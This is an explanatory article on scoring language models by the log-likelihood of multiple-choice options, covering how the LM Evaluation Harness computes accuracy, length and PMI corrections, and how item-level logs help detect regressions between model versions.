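# Likelihood-based multiple-choice accuracy for language models, and its use to detect regression between model versions

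## What a language model's probabilities are and why they can be used to mark a test

Likelihood-based multiple-choice accuracy measures how well a language model answers test questions without having it write an answer. For each question, the test software computes the probability the model gives each answer option as a continuation of the question. The question counts as right if the correct option has the highest probability, and accuracy is the share of questions that count as right.

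Model developers run such tests repeatedly, for example on a model still in training or on a compressed copy of a finished one, often to check whether a change has made the model worse. A drop in accuracy from 62% to 61% can mean real damage, but chance or a changed setting in the test software can also cause it.

### How a model gives a text a probability

A language model is a program that predicts upcoming text. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models*, define it more exactly as a model that assigns a probability to each possible next word. After "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", "blue" and "clear" should get a high probability and "refrigerator" a very low one.

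Large language models process text as tokens, which are pieces of text ranging from a single character to a whole word. Each token has a number, because the model is a mathematical function that takes only numbers as input. A program called the tokenizer cuts text into tokens, and the full set of tokens is the model's vocabulary. Most tokenizers now get their vocabulary from statistics, according to *What is model evaluation about?*, a guidebook from the Open Evals team at the AI company Hugging Face. Pieces that occur often in a reference text become single tokens, while a rarer word such as "dissimilarity" may be split into "dis", "similar" and "ity". Tokenizers differ, so the same answer can be two tokens long for one model and four for another.

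Given some text, the model computes one raw number for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities for the next token that add up to 1. A chatbot writes by picking a token from this distribution, adding it to the text and running the model again. Marking a test by likelihood uses the probabilities directly, without generating any text.

Most answers are longer than one token, so their probability is calculated with the chain rule. This multiplies the probability of the first token by the probability of the second given the first, then by the probability of the third given the first two, and so on. For example, a tokenizer might split "the mitochondria", an option for the question "Where does a cell make most of its ATP?", into three tokens. The probabilities below are invented.

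| Token | Probability, given all the text before it | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| mitochond | 0.2 | −1.61 |
| ria | 0.9 | −0.11 |
| Whole option | 0.09 (product) | −2.41 (sum) |

The last token has a probability of 0.9 because little except "ria" or "rion" can follow "mitochond". Suppose the wrong option "the cell membrane" has token probabilities of 0.5, 0.04 and 0.6. Their product is 0.012, with a logarithm of −4.42. The model gives the correct option 7.5 times the probability of this wrong one.

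The right-hand column is the one that software uses in practice. Products of probabilities shrink quickly: Jurafsky and Martin work out the probability of the sentence "I want English food" under a small model of restaurant queries, and five factors already bring it down to 0.000031. Longer texts run into numerical underflow, where the product becomes too small for the computer to tell from zero. In 16-bit arithmetic, eight tokens with a probability of one in ten each are enough for that. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities and avoids the problem. For a question x and an option made of the tokens y₁, y₂ and y₃, the sum is

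log P(y₁, y₂, y₃ | x) = log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + log P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂)

where the bar means "given". This sum is the option's log-likelihood. It is never above zero, and the closer it lies to zero, the more probable the text. Since a larger probability always has a larger logarithm, ranking the options by log-likelihood gives the same order as ranking them by probability.

### Items, chance level and solved examples

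A multiple-choice item has a question and a fixed set of options, one of them correct. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), for years one of the most quoted benchmarks, covers 57 subjects and has four options per item. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* includes an MMLU item about how glucose gets into a muscle cell. The correct option names the transporter proteins GLUT4, and a wrong one names the enzyme hexokinase.

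Someone who guesses blindly gets a quarter of such items right. This chance level is one divided by the number of options, so it is 25% for MMLU and 33% for *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a test of higher mathematics with three options per question. An accuracy can't be interpreted without knowing the chance level. To make benchmarks comparable, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, include a rescaling that subtracts the chance level from the accuracy and divides the result by one minus the chance level. Chance becomes 0, a perfect score stays 1, and anything below chance is set to 0. An accuracy of 40% becomes 0.2 on a four-option test and 0.1 on a three-option test. If a model already scores near chance on a benchmark, its score can hardly fall further, so a comparison there will reveal little about damage.

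Testers often put a few solved items before the question. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, calls a prompt few-shot if it contains several solved items, one-shot if it contains one, and zero-shot if it contains none. The solved items change only the text the model receives, not its weights, which are the numbers adjusted during training.

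The examples largely convey the form of the task. Brown and colleagues show this with LAMBADA, a benchmark that asks for the last word of a passage. The passage doesn't indicate that exactly one word should follow, so a language model gives some probability to other continuations. GPT-3 scored 76.2% on LAMBADA with no examples and 86.4% with several, which Brown and colleagues wrote as sentences with a blank to fill. It scored only 72.5% with one example, and the smallest model in the family lost almost 20% with the few-shot format. A model needs a certain level of ability to benefit from examples.

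There is nonetheless good evidence for using examples with base models, which the next paragraphs explain. Qian and colleagues tested 26 small models in Norwegian, Finnish, French and Spanish, each at 11 points in its training, and compared pairs of test set-ups that differed in a single choice. They judged a set-up by whether its scores rose steadily with training, were clearly above chance and ranked the models consistently. Five examples did better than none in 70% of these comparisons, and in 84% when judged only on steady improvement.

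### Base models and why nobody asks them to write the answer

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text to predict the next token. This stage is called pre-training, and it produces a base model. In *GLM-4.5* (2025), the technical report on a model of that name, the base model is the last copy saved during pre-training, which had seen no instruction data. Further training on instructions and sample conversations turns a base model into an instruction-tuned model, the kind used in chatbots.

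A base model continues text, and an exam question has many plausible continuations. The model may give the correct answer and stop, answer correctly and keep writing, or add a second question, as an exam paper would. The *HyperCLOVA X Technical Report* (2024), on a Korean model, describes marking ARC, a set of school science questions, by comparing only the beginning of each reply with the expected answer, to be fair to base models that write more than the answer.

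This reflects a more general difficulty, which *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) calls the Key Problem. The same idea can be worded in many ways, and the best automatic tools for deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing are the models under test. Multiple choice avoids this problem by fixing the possible answers in advance. Biderman and colleagues develop the LM Evaluation Harness, the best-known harness (software that turns a benchmark into requests to a model, scores the results and reports accuracy).

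If the model writes its reply, however, a program has to find the chosen option in it, and such answer parsers make mistakes. According to the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of models and how their developers tested them, the parsers in open-source harnesses may miss correct answers because of formatting. The developers' own MMLU test reads the model's most probable next token. If that token is not a valid letter, the test falls back on likelihood scoring and takes whichever of A, B, C and D has the highest probability.

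Scoring the options from the start removes the need for a parser. *Evaluate LLMs Using Log-Probabilities*, in NVIDIA's software documentation, recommends this method for base models because the model need not follow complex instructions or keep to an output format. This slightly overstates the advantage, because a prompt that lists the options under letters still requires the model to make sense of the layout. Qian and colleagues found this layout the least informative one for their small models.

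Likelihood scoring also avoids sampling, the random draw that usually picks each token of a reply. Two samples from the same model can differ, so a careful tester repeats the run. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on an open model, gives averages over 64 runs for logic puzzles and the mathematics competition AIME, with up to 32,768 tokens allowed per reply. For ARC's harder questions and several other multiple-choice sets, the developers compared the options' probabilities instead. That comparison involves no randomness, so repeating it on the same machine with the same settings should give the same or very nearly the same scores.

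Scoring by probability also takes little computation. A model writes a reply one token at a time, and each step has to wait for the one before. It can process a finished text in a single pass, which gives its predictions for every position at once. According to Biderman and colleagues, an item takes at most one pass per option, and fewer where an option is a single token. This matters because the volume of testing is large. For their small models alone, Qian and colleagues tested 286 saved copies, each on 14 to 35 tasks, many of them in several wordings.

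To mark a test this way, the tester must be able to see the model's probabilities, which many companies that offer models over the internet do not return. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* therefore ranks options by log-likelihood only for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and has closed models write their answers. A developer comparing versions of an in-house model can see the probabilities.

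The evaluation of GPT-3 was an early prominent use of the method. On multiple-choice tasks, Brown and colleagues placed solved items before the question and compared the likelihood of each completion, in most cases after correcting for length. On HellaSwag, where the model must choose the right ending to a short description, GPT-3 scored 79.3% with several examples and 78.9% with none. Their paper explains the method in only one paragraph. Biderman and colleagues report that many later projects trace their test methods back to that explanation, though it lacks several refinements that have since become common.

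Likelihood scoring is now used on a narrower range of models. For models that have gone through instruction tuning or similar training, the Open Evals guidebook describes written answers as the main form of test, because the aim is to see whether such a model can produce a useful reply. Evaluators still regularly use likelihood scoring on base models and on compressed copies of models.

### Versions of a model, and what it means for one to regress

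A comparison needs an old version of the model, which serves as the baseline, and a new version. The new version may be the next public release under the same name, or a fine-tuned model, which is a finished model that someone has trained further, often for a narrow purpose. It may also be a checkpoint, one of the copies that developers save at intervals during training, compared with the checkpoint before it. Open Evals advises testing checkpoints during training, in case a disturbance in training has made the model start to decline.

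Quantized copies are another common kind. They store or compute a model's numbers with fewer bits, for instance 4 instead of 16, to save memory and time. This makes each number slightly less exact, so researchers usually run a harness to check whether the rounding errors add up to worse answers. *Float8@2bits* (2026), a paper on compression to very few bits, used the LM Evaluation Harness to measure plain accuracy on MMLU, HellaSwag, both parts of ARC and several other sets.

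An operator may leave a model's weights unchanged but move it to other hardware or switch to a different inference library, the software that runs the model and returns its output. Open Evals lists both as changes that can alter test results even when the test code is identical, along with changes to the batch size (how many requests the machine processes together) and the numerical precision at which the software loads the model. To a user, such a change could look just like a new model, so it also counts as a new version.

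Informally, a new version has regressed when it has become worse at something the old version could do. Fourrier (2025), in *Panorama of LM evaluations*, lists "non-regression" among the reasons model builders run evaluations, alongside finding the best training method. A model can regress in one subject without its overall accuracy falling. If a fine-tuned model answers twenty more law items correctly and twenty fewer chemistry items, its accuracy on the whole benchmark stays the same.

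## How a harness scores one question, step by step

A tester needs a result for every question to find those that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. The LM Evaluation Harness, developed by the research group EleutherAI, produces these results in a fixed sequence, which its page *Concepts & Architecture* describes. The harness reads an item from a dataset, builds a prompt from it, sends requests to the model, scores the numbers the model returns and averages the scores.

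Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2026) published version 0.4.12 of the harness in May, as *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness*. The online documentation describes version 0.5, which has new scoring code, according to the LM Evaluation Harness *Migration Guide*. For plain accuracy, the new code still follows the procedure Biderman and colleagues describe.

### From a dataset row to four requests

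The example here is a question from ARC-Easy, the easier part of the ARC science questions. It appears in *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for testing language models. The question is "Earth's core is primarily composed of which of the following materials?" and the options are basalt, iron (the correct answer), magma and quartz.

A short configuration file defines how the harness turns dataset rows into requests. Three of the fields listed in the LM Evaluation Harness page *TaskConfig* matter most for multiple choice. The field `doc_to_text` holds a template for the prompt, `doc_to_choice` lists the options, and `doc_to_target` gives the position of the correct one. Positions count from 0, so iron, the second option, has position 1. For this item, the template might put "Question:" before the question and end the prompt with "Answer:" on a new line.

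In cloze scoring, the harness scores each option's full text as a continuation of the question, without including the other options in the prompt. If the prompt lists the options under letters, the harness follows the same steps but scores the letters instead.

If the tester asks for solved examples, the harness places them before the question, separated by blank lines. By default, it samples them at random from a part of the dataset specified in the configuration. A tester comparing two model versions therefore has to make sure that both are given the same examples, for instance by listing them in the configuration.

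The harness then forms one request per option. Each request consists of a context, which is the whole prompt including any solved examples, and a continuation, which is the option. The four requests for this item differ only in the continuation.

### The space between prompt and option

"Answer:" and "iron" need a space between them. The harness inserts it by default as the first character of the option, so the continuation is " iron" with a leading space. The LM Evaluation Harness guide *Your First Task* warns people who write configuration files not to add their own spaces here.

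The position of the space matters because most tokenizers attach a space to the word after it. In the model's training text, " iron" is mostly a single token and rarely a lone space followed by "iron". If the prompt ended in a space, the option's probability would partly reflect this unusual split. Gu and colleagues note that single letters have the same problem, since most tokenizers treat a letter at the start of a line as a different token from the same letter after a space. In their lettered prompts, they put a space before each letter in the list so that it is the same token as the letter the model has to predict.

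If a prompt ends in spaces, the harness moves them to the front of the option. It then tokenizes the prompt and option as one text, tokenizes the prompt alone to count its tokens, and removes that many from the start of the combined sequence, leaving the option's tokens. The split falls in the wrong place if a single token covers both the last character of the prompt and the first of the option. This can still happen, but Biderman and colleagues expect that moving the spaces prevents it from causing trouble in the vast majority of cases.

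NVIDIA's test software offers the same kind of scoring, and its example configuration has the space typed into each option by hand. Omitting the space from the options would change which tokens the software scores.

### One pass through the model

Suppose the prompt has 18 tokens and the tokenizer splits " magma" into " mag" and "ma". The harness gets the log-likelihood of this option in four steps:

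1. It joins the prompt and the option, which makes 20 tokens, and removes the last one. The model has no need of "ma" as input, because nobody asks what comes after it.
2. It runs the model once on the remaining 19 tokens. The output is a table with 19 rows, and each row has one raw number for every token in the vocabulary. Row 18 holds the predictions for the token after "Answer:", and row 19 those for the token after " mag".
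3. It applies the softmax function to these last two rows and takes logarithms.
4. It looks up " mag" in row 18 and "ma" in row 19, and adds the two log-probabilities.

The model receives " mag" as input even if it would have started its own answer with a different word, and the harness reads the probability the model assigns to "ma" as the next token. This is usually called teacher forcing, and *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* also uses that term for its scoring. One pass is enough because the model predicts each token only from the tokens before it.

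The first 17 rows contain predictions for the prompt's own tokens, and the harness discards them. They would add the same amount to the score of all four options, so they couldn't change the ranking. If a request has an empty context, the harness substitutes a special token, usually the one that marks the start or end of text, so that the model has something from which to predict the option's first token.

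This is the chain-rule sum from before, written for a prompt x and an option y with any number m of tokens:

log P(y | x) = Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁), with i running from 1 to m.

EleutherAI's *Multiple Choice Normalization* explains that this raw score corresponds to the probability that the model would produce the option if it sampled text after this prompt.

The table applies the formula to the example. Both the token splits and the probabilities are invented.

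| Position | Option | Token probabilities | Log-probabilities | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | basalt | 0.05, 0.80 | −3.00, −0.22 | −3.22 |
| 1 | iron | 0.30 | −1.20 | −1.20 |
| 2 | magma | 0.12, 0.95 | −2.12, −0.05 | −2.17 |
| 3 | quartz | 0.01, 0.98 | −4.61, −0.02 | −4.63 |

Iron has the highest log-likelihood, and its position matches the one in `doc_to_target`, so the item scores 1. If another option had won, even narrowly, the item would have scored 0. The probabilities of the four options add up to only about 0.46, because the model also assigns probability to continuations that are not on the list, such as "the" or "a". The harness ignores these when it picks the winner.

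### From items to an accuracy

The harness repeats this for every item and takes the mean of the zeros and ones. It reports the result under the name `acc`. With N items, where item j has the prompt xⱼ, the options aⱼ₀, aⱼ₁ and so on, and the correct position gⱼ, the formula is

acc = (1/N) · (number of items j for which the k that maximises log P(aⱼₖ | xⱼ) equals gⱼ).

In simplified code, the whole procedure looks like this:

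```
for item in items:
    context = solved_examples + fill_template(item)
    c = tokenize(context)
    scores = []
    for option in item.options:
        t = tokenize(context + " " + option)
        logp = log_softmax(model(t[:-1]))   # row i predicts token i+1
        scores.append(sum(logp[i-1][t[i]] for i in range(len(c), len(t))))
    item.correct = 1 if argmax(scores) == item.target else 0
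    save(item.id, scores, item.correct)
acc = mean(item.correct for item in items)
```

The code in the LM Evaluation Harness page *Metrics* picks the highest-scoring option with `argmax`, a function from the numerical library NumPy that returns the first of any tied options. It also returns the first option if every score is "not a number", the value a computer gives for an undefined result. A compressed copy of a model that produces only such scores would get an item right whenever the correct option is listed first. On a four-option test with well-mixed answers, its accuracy would be about 25%, which looks like ordinary chance performance, so an accuracy near chance is a reason to check the log-likelihoods themselves.

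The same code also uses the name `acc` for tasks with only one continuation to score, such as the missing last word of a passage. These tasks have no options to rank, so `acc` is the share of items where the model's most probable output exactly matches the expected text. This is harder than ranking the right answer above three wrong options, so two results labelled `acc` may not measure the same thing.

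Benchmarks with several parts also need an averaging method. MMLU, for example, has 57 subjects of different sizes. Biderman and colleagues consider it correct to average over all items, as MMLU's official script does, which gives larger subjects more weight. Averaging the 57 subject accuracies instead can shift the result by several percentage points, and many reports don't specify the method.

### What else a run records

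For each request, the model's side of the harness returns the log-likelihood and a yes-or-no flag, described in the LM Evaluation Harness page *LM Base Class*. The flag is "yes" if the model would produce the option by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. The harness can check this without another pass through the model, because it already has the predictions for each position of the option. It only needs to check whether the option's token is the most probable one at every position.

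An item can count as correct even when the flag is "no". In the invented example, " iron" has a probability of 0.30. If " the" had a probability of 0.35, greedy decoding would begin with " the", yet iron would still score higher than the other three options. The metric `exact_match_mc` counts only the items where the correct option has the flag "yes". The current code can also report the log-probability of the correct option, and it reports a length-normalised accuracy, `acc_norm`, for multiple-choice tasks by default.

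The harness prints a standard error next to each accuracy, which indicates how much the figure might vary by chance. For a simple mean such as accuracy, the current code divides the standard deviation of the item scores by the square root of the number of items. At an accuracy of 50%, this gives about 1.5 percentage points for the 1,172 items in ARC's harder part and about 0.4 points for the 14,042 items in MMLU. Biderman and colleagues describe a different method, bootstrapping, which draws many random samples from the item scores and measures how much their averages vary. The current code uses bootstrapping only for more complicated metrics.

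This standard error treats the questions as a random sample from a larger pool. It estimates how much the accuracy would vary from one sample of questions to another, not how much it would vary if the tester reran the same questions. It is also calculated separately for each version, so it doesn't account for the fact that two versions' scores on the same questions are usually positively correlated.

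### Why the item-level log has to be kept

A run's summary contains averages and standard errors. The `--log_samples` option also saves each item's score and the model's outputs to disk. According to Biderman and colleagues, this lets a tester re-examine the outputs later without further computation.

Anyone who may want to compare versions later needs this log. Suppose the old version gets 620 of 1,000 items right and the new version 610. The new version may have lost 10 items and gained none, or lost 160 and gained 150. A tester who kept only the averages can't tell which happened without running the old version again, which may be impossible if its weights are gone or the server has since changed.

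The log-likelihoods are worth saving along with the marks. They show how close each decision was (in the example, iron leads magma by 0.97), and the tester can use them later to compute a different metric for both versions. To match items reliably, the tester should also keep each item's identifier, the exact prompt and the task's version number. Under the harness's guidelines, authors should raise that number whenever a change breaks comparability.

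The harness's optional cache, which stores the results of earlier requests, can also cause a mistake. The code in the LM Evaluation Harness documentation builds the lookup key from the type and text of the request, without the model's name. If a tester runs the new version with the old version's cache, the harness will return the old log-likelihoods and the two versions will appear identical, so each version needs its own cache file.

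### When the ending is the same and the contexts differ

WinoGrande, a collection of about 44,000 fill-in-the-blank problems, needs a variant of the procedure. The documentation of EvalScope, another harness, includes the item "Sarah was a much better surgeon than Maria so _ always got the easier cases". The options are Sarah and Maria, and the correct one is Maria.

The words that decide the answer come after the blank, so scoring each name as a continuation would leave them out. The LM Evaluation Harness instead fills the blank with each name in turn, creating one context that ends in "so Sarah" and another that ends in "so Maria". It scores the rest of the sentence as the continuation of each context and chooses the name that makes this ending more probable. The `multiple_inputs` setting in the configuration file turns on this arrangement. The harness's notes on *WinoGrande* call this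 method partial evaluation and credit it to a 2018 paper by Trinh and Le.

"Partial" refers to the part of the sentence that counts. The probability of the name and the ending together is the product of two factors:

P(name, ending | beginning) = P(name | beginning) · P(ending | beginning, name)

Partial evaluation uses only the second factor. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the log-likelihood of the ending is −12.0 after Sarah and −11.5 after Maria. Maria, the correct answer, scores higher. Suppose also that the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to Sarah as the next name and 0.2 to Maria. Adding the logarithms of these probabilities gives −12.69 for Sarah and −13.11 for Maria, so Sarah would score higher if the first factor were included. That factor measures how expected a name is before the decisive words appear, so it makes sense to leave it out.

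Both requests score the same ending, so a difference in length between the options has little effect on the comparison. Gu and colleagues therefore apply no length correction when they score WinoGrande this way.

### The cost in passes through the model

MMLU has 14,042 items with four options each, so one pass per option would take 56,168 passes. But one pass can score all of an item's single-token options, because the row of predictions after the prompt contains a probability for every token in the vocabulary. In the example about the Earth's core, the pass for magma also gives the score for iron, so the item needs three passes instead of four. If the options are the letters A to D, each item needs only one pass, and all of MMLU needs 14,042.

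Longer options still share their prompt, which is often by far the longest part of the text. With a 600-token prompt, made up mostly of solved examples, and four options of five tokens each, four separate passes process 4 × 604 = 2,416 tokens. The model's internal results for the prompt are the same in every pass because they depend only on tokens to the left. Software that stores and reuses these results processes the prompt once and then four tokens per option, for a total of 616. Whether this happens depends on the inference library the harness uses. WinoGrande benefits less because its two contexts are identical only up to the blank.

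Testers can also save time by using fewer items. For most benchmarks with more than 1,500 items, Gu and colleagues sample 1,000, always with the same random seed so that every model gets the same questions. They argue that prompt format and similar choices affect scores more than the additional items would. This argument is reasonable for published scores that come from different set-ups, but weaker for two versions tested with an identical prompt, because format is no longer a source of difference. A small loss is then easier to detect on all 10,042 items of HellaSwag's validation set than on a sample of 1,000.

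## Correcting for the length and the general likelihood of an answer

To compute the accuracy it reports as `acc`, the harness ranks the options by their uncorrected log-likelihood. This score depends on how well an option answers the question, but also on its length and how common its wording is.

Each additional token multiplies an option's probability by a number below one, so long options tend to score lower. "Iron and nickel" can't be more probable than "iron", since any text that begins with the first also begins with the second. A long option can still outscore a short one with different wording. Options with common wording also tend to score higher. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2025) gives the example of a model that labels reviews "good" or "atrocious". The model is biased towards "good" whatever the review says, because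 that word occurred more often in its training text.

When Llama 3.1 8B sorted texts into ten equally frequent topics using raw scores, it chose "Health" and "Sports" far too often. These were the only two topic names that were a single token long.

A test designer can avoid the length problem by writing options of equal length. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026), which tests whether models can identify the numerical precision they run at, does this with options such as "16-bit". But an option can still score higher because its wording is common, and the options in most benchmarks differ in length, so testers usually correct the scores.

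### Five rules applied to one item

In the table below, ℓ is an option's log-likelihood given the prompt, and ℓ₀ is its log-likelihood without the question.

| Rule | Score | Extra passes through the model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | ℓ | none | favours short and common options |
| Per token | ℓ ÷ number of tokens | none | depends on the tokenizer, often favours long options |
| Per character | ℓ ÷ number of characters | none | often favours long options |
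| Per byte | ℓ ÷ number of bytes | none | as per character, and depends on the script |
| PMI | ℓ − ℓ₀ | one per option | penalises options that are likely answers to many questions |

An invented item shows how much the choice can matter. The question is "What do most people lie in when they wash at home?", and the correct option is "a bathtub". Suppose the tokenizer splits "bathtub" into "bath" and "tub", and "whirlpool" into "whirl" and "pool".

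| Option | ℓ (raw) | ℓ₀ | Tokens | Characters | Per token | Per character | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a sink | −4.8 | −9.0 | 2 | 6 | −2.40 | −0.80 | 4.2 |
| a bathtub | −6.0 | −12.5 | 3 | 9 | −2.00 | −0.67 | 6.5 |
| a whirlpool bath | −8.8 | −14.3 | 4 | 16 | −2.20 | −0.55 | 5.5 |

The sink ranks first by raw score, the whirlpool bath by per-character score, and the bathtub by PMI, so whether the model gets the item right depends on the scoring rule. This example is designed to make the rules disagree, so it doesn't show which rule is best in general.

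The per-token score is the average log-probability of the option's tokens. This was the usual length correction in the tests of GPT-3. Here the bathtub has the highest score, but only because of how the tokenizer splits the words. If "bathtub" were a single token, its score would be −6.0 ÷ 2 = −3.00, and the whirlpool bath would score highest. EleutherAI left this rule out of its harness because two models that give every text the same log-likelihood can get different scores if their tokenizers differ. This objection applies when a new release has a new tokenizer, but not when a tester compares a model with its quantized copy, since both use the same tokenizer.

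Dividing by characters avoids this dependence but has its own quirks. Gu and colleagues include the leading space in the length, which makes the three options 7, 10 and 17 characters long. The whirlpool bath still scores highest, but counting the space could change the top option on a closer item. They also found that the per-character rule slightly improved some models' scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. They call this an accident of spelling. If "yes" and "no" both have a log-likelihood of −0.7, "yes" scores −0.23 per letter and "no" scores −0.35, because "yes" has one more letter.

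PMI measures how much the question raises an option's probability. In the example, the question makes "a bathtub" about 665 times as probable as it is without the question, "a whirlpool bath" 245 times and "a sink" 67 times. The harness needs an extra pass for each option to get ℓ₀, but these passes are short because they leave out the question. Gu and colleagues use only "Answer:" as the prompt.

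PMI complicates comparing versions, because a change in either log-likelihood can change the result. Suppose a new version gives all three options the same log-likelihoods after the question as the old one did, but its ℓ₀ for "a whirlpool bath" is −15.6 instead of −14.3. That option's PMI score rises to 6.8, and the new version gets the item wrong.

### What `acc_norm` divides by

The definition of `acc_norm`, the harness's length-normalised accuracy, differs between documents. EleutherAI's original post on the subject defines it as accuracy normalised by length in bytes. The current LM Evaluation Harness documentation normalises it by length in characters and lists a separate metric, `acc_bytes`, for normalising by bytes. Gu and colleagues already described it as a per-character score in 2024.

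The two rules give identical scores for plain English text, because UTF-8, the usual way of storing text, uses one byte for each unaccented Latin letter, digit or space. It uses two bytes for an accented Latin letter or a Cyrillic letter, and three for most Chinese characters.

The per-character and per-byte rules can pick different answers when the options differ in their number of bytes per character. If all the options are in a script whose characters take three bytes each, every per-byte score is a third of the per-character score, and the same option wins under both rules. Take a Chinese question about which molecule stores genetic information, with the options "DNA" (correct) and "蛋白质" (protein). Both are three characters long, but "DNA" takes three bytes and "蛋白质" takes nine. With invented log-likelihoods of −6.0 for "DNA" and −7.5 for "蛋白质", "DNA" wins per character, with −2.0 against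 −2.5, but "蛋白质" wins per byte, with −0.83 against −2.0.

A tester who compares an old result in such a language with a new one should therefore check which definition each harness version used.

### Why division by length often goes too far

Dividing by length assumes that an option twice as long should have a log-likelihood twice as negative, but later tokens are often much easier to predict than the first. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that after "Business &", the token "Finance" may be almost certain. That token adds to the label's length but barely lowers its log-likelihood, so the average improves. When they divided by length in the ten-topic test, the bias toward short names weakened, but the model chose "Business & Finance" too often.

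A little algebra shows how this produces a preference for long options. Suppose the first token of every option lowers the log-likelihood by f, and each later token lowers it by a smaller amount r. An option with n tokens then has

ℓ = −f − (n − 1)r

and its per-token score is

ℓ ÷ n = −r − (f − r) ÷ n.

The last term shrinks as n grows, so the per-token score rises with length. With f = 4 and r = 0.5, options of one, two and four tokens have raw scores of −4.0, −4.5 and −5.5, and per-token scores of −4.0, −2.25 and −1.38. The shortest option has the highest raw score and the longest has the highest per-token score, even though the options differ only in length. Dividing by the number of tokens removes the length effect only if f equals r.

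Oostermeijer (2026), in *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias*, found that length normalisation often over-corrects on real benchmarks, creating a bias towards longer answers. The bias of each score depends on how the lengths of the options are distributed, so neither the raw nor the length-normalised score is right for every benchmark.

Oostermeijer's alternative is Bayesian accuracy, which computes the posterior probability of each option under an explicit prior over answer length. In Bayesian statistics, a prior is a weight given to each possibility before looking at the evidence, and the posterior is the probability that results from combining the two. For an option aₖ with nₖ tokens and a weight w(nₖ) that depends only on length, Bayes' rule gives

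posterior of aₖ = P(aₖ | x) · w(nₖ) ÷ Σⱼ P(aⱼ | x) · w(nⱼ).

The sum in the denominator is the same for all options, so it doesn't affect the ranking. What remains is the option's log-likelihood plus the logarithm of its weight. The simplest useful weight is w(n) = e^(λn), where λ is a constant. This is an illustration of the principle, and Oostermeijer's own prior may take a different form. The score becomes

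ℓ + λn.

This rule adds a fixed amount to the score for each token, whereas normalisation divides the score by the length. In the algebraic example, setting λ to r gives every option the same score, −f + r, whatever its length. Addition can remove any linear effect of length, but division can do so only if the line passes through zero.

For the bathtub item, a λ of 1.5 gives scores of −1.8 for the sink, −1.5 for the bathtub and −2.8 for the whirlpool bath. The bathtub scores highest for any λ between 1.2 and 2.8. A tester could estimate λ by fitting a line to the lengths and log-likelihoods of all the options in a benchmark. Neither this nor Oostermeijer's method needs extra passes through the model.

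Across the benchmarks and numbers of solved examples that Oostermeijer tested, Bayesian accuracy consistently had less length bias than either raw or length-normalised accuracy. This is good evidence that the rule does what it was designed to do, but not that it gives higher accuracy. It shouldn't always do so, because if the correct options in a benchmark happen to be longer than the wrong ones, a rule that favours long options will raise accuracy for a bad reason. Correcting for length also doesn't remove the advantage of common wording.

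The direction of the bias can also differ from what the formulas suggest. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) tests models that take both images and text, and splits the items by whether the correct option is shorter or longer. Both PMI and division by length improved accuracy on items with a shorter correct option and reduced it on items with a longer one. This is surprising because division by length normally helps long options. The average gain was small or negative. These results are a reason to measure the bias on such a split before choosing a correction, since an overall average can hide two large changes in opposite directions.

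### Synonyms that share the probability

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) made PMI widely known. It argues that raw scores underestimate models because a language model spreads its probability over every possible text, including different ways of expressing the same idea. Its example is a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water, with the options "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". A model may give most of the probability to "Bathtub", a correct answer that is not among the options. This leaves little for "Whirlpool bath", and a common but wrong option such as "Puddle" can score higher.

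This is called surface form competition. The effect can be large even between near-identical answers. For example, GPT-3 assigned a log-likelihood of about −16 to "it was 3 AM" as the reason a bar closed, and about −20 to a version with "3:30AM". The second answer explains the closure just as well but is about 55 times less probable.

PMI compensates by comparing each option's probability after the question with its usual probability. "Whirlpool bath" is rare with or without the question, so its rarity largely cancels out. Holtzman and colleagues found that the probability of an answer with no context varied widely, because models are not trained to estimate it, so they compute ℓ₀ after a short phrase typical of the task, such as "? the answer is:" for the everyday-knowledge test CommonsenseQA.

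They compared the rules without solved examples on 16 test sets, using GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of several sizes. PMI was best or tied for best on between 62.5% and 87% of the sets, depending on the model. These are some of the accuracies for the largest GPT-3, in per cent:

| Benchmark | Raw | Per token | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
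| ARC, harder part | 40.2 | 43.2 | 45.5 |
| ARC-Easy | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

PMI fails in the last two rows. Many wrong endings in HellaSwag are on topic but strange in themselves, so a model can reject them without relying much on the beginning of the story. PMI subtracts the information that makes this possible. In ARC-Easy, Holtzman and colleagues found many correct answers that were stock phrases, and a rule that favours likely phrases does well on those.

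They also suggest that dividing by the number of tokens works because tokenizers tend to produce vocabularies in which most tokens are about equally frequent. The number of tokens is then a rough estimate of how improbable a text is in general, which PMI measures directly. On this view, the per-token rule approximates PMI with less compute, though it divides rather than subtracts.

PMI has a further weakness, which follows from its symmetry. By Bayes' rule,

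log P(a | x) − log P(a) = log P(x | a) − log P(x).

The last term is the same for every option, so PMI in effect picks the answer that makes the question most probable. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, note that this replaces one kind of competition with another. An answer that fits many questions, as "water" might in a science test, splits its probability among them and gets a lower PMI score.

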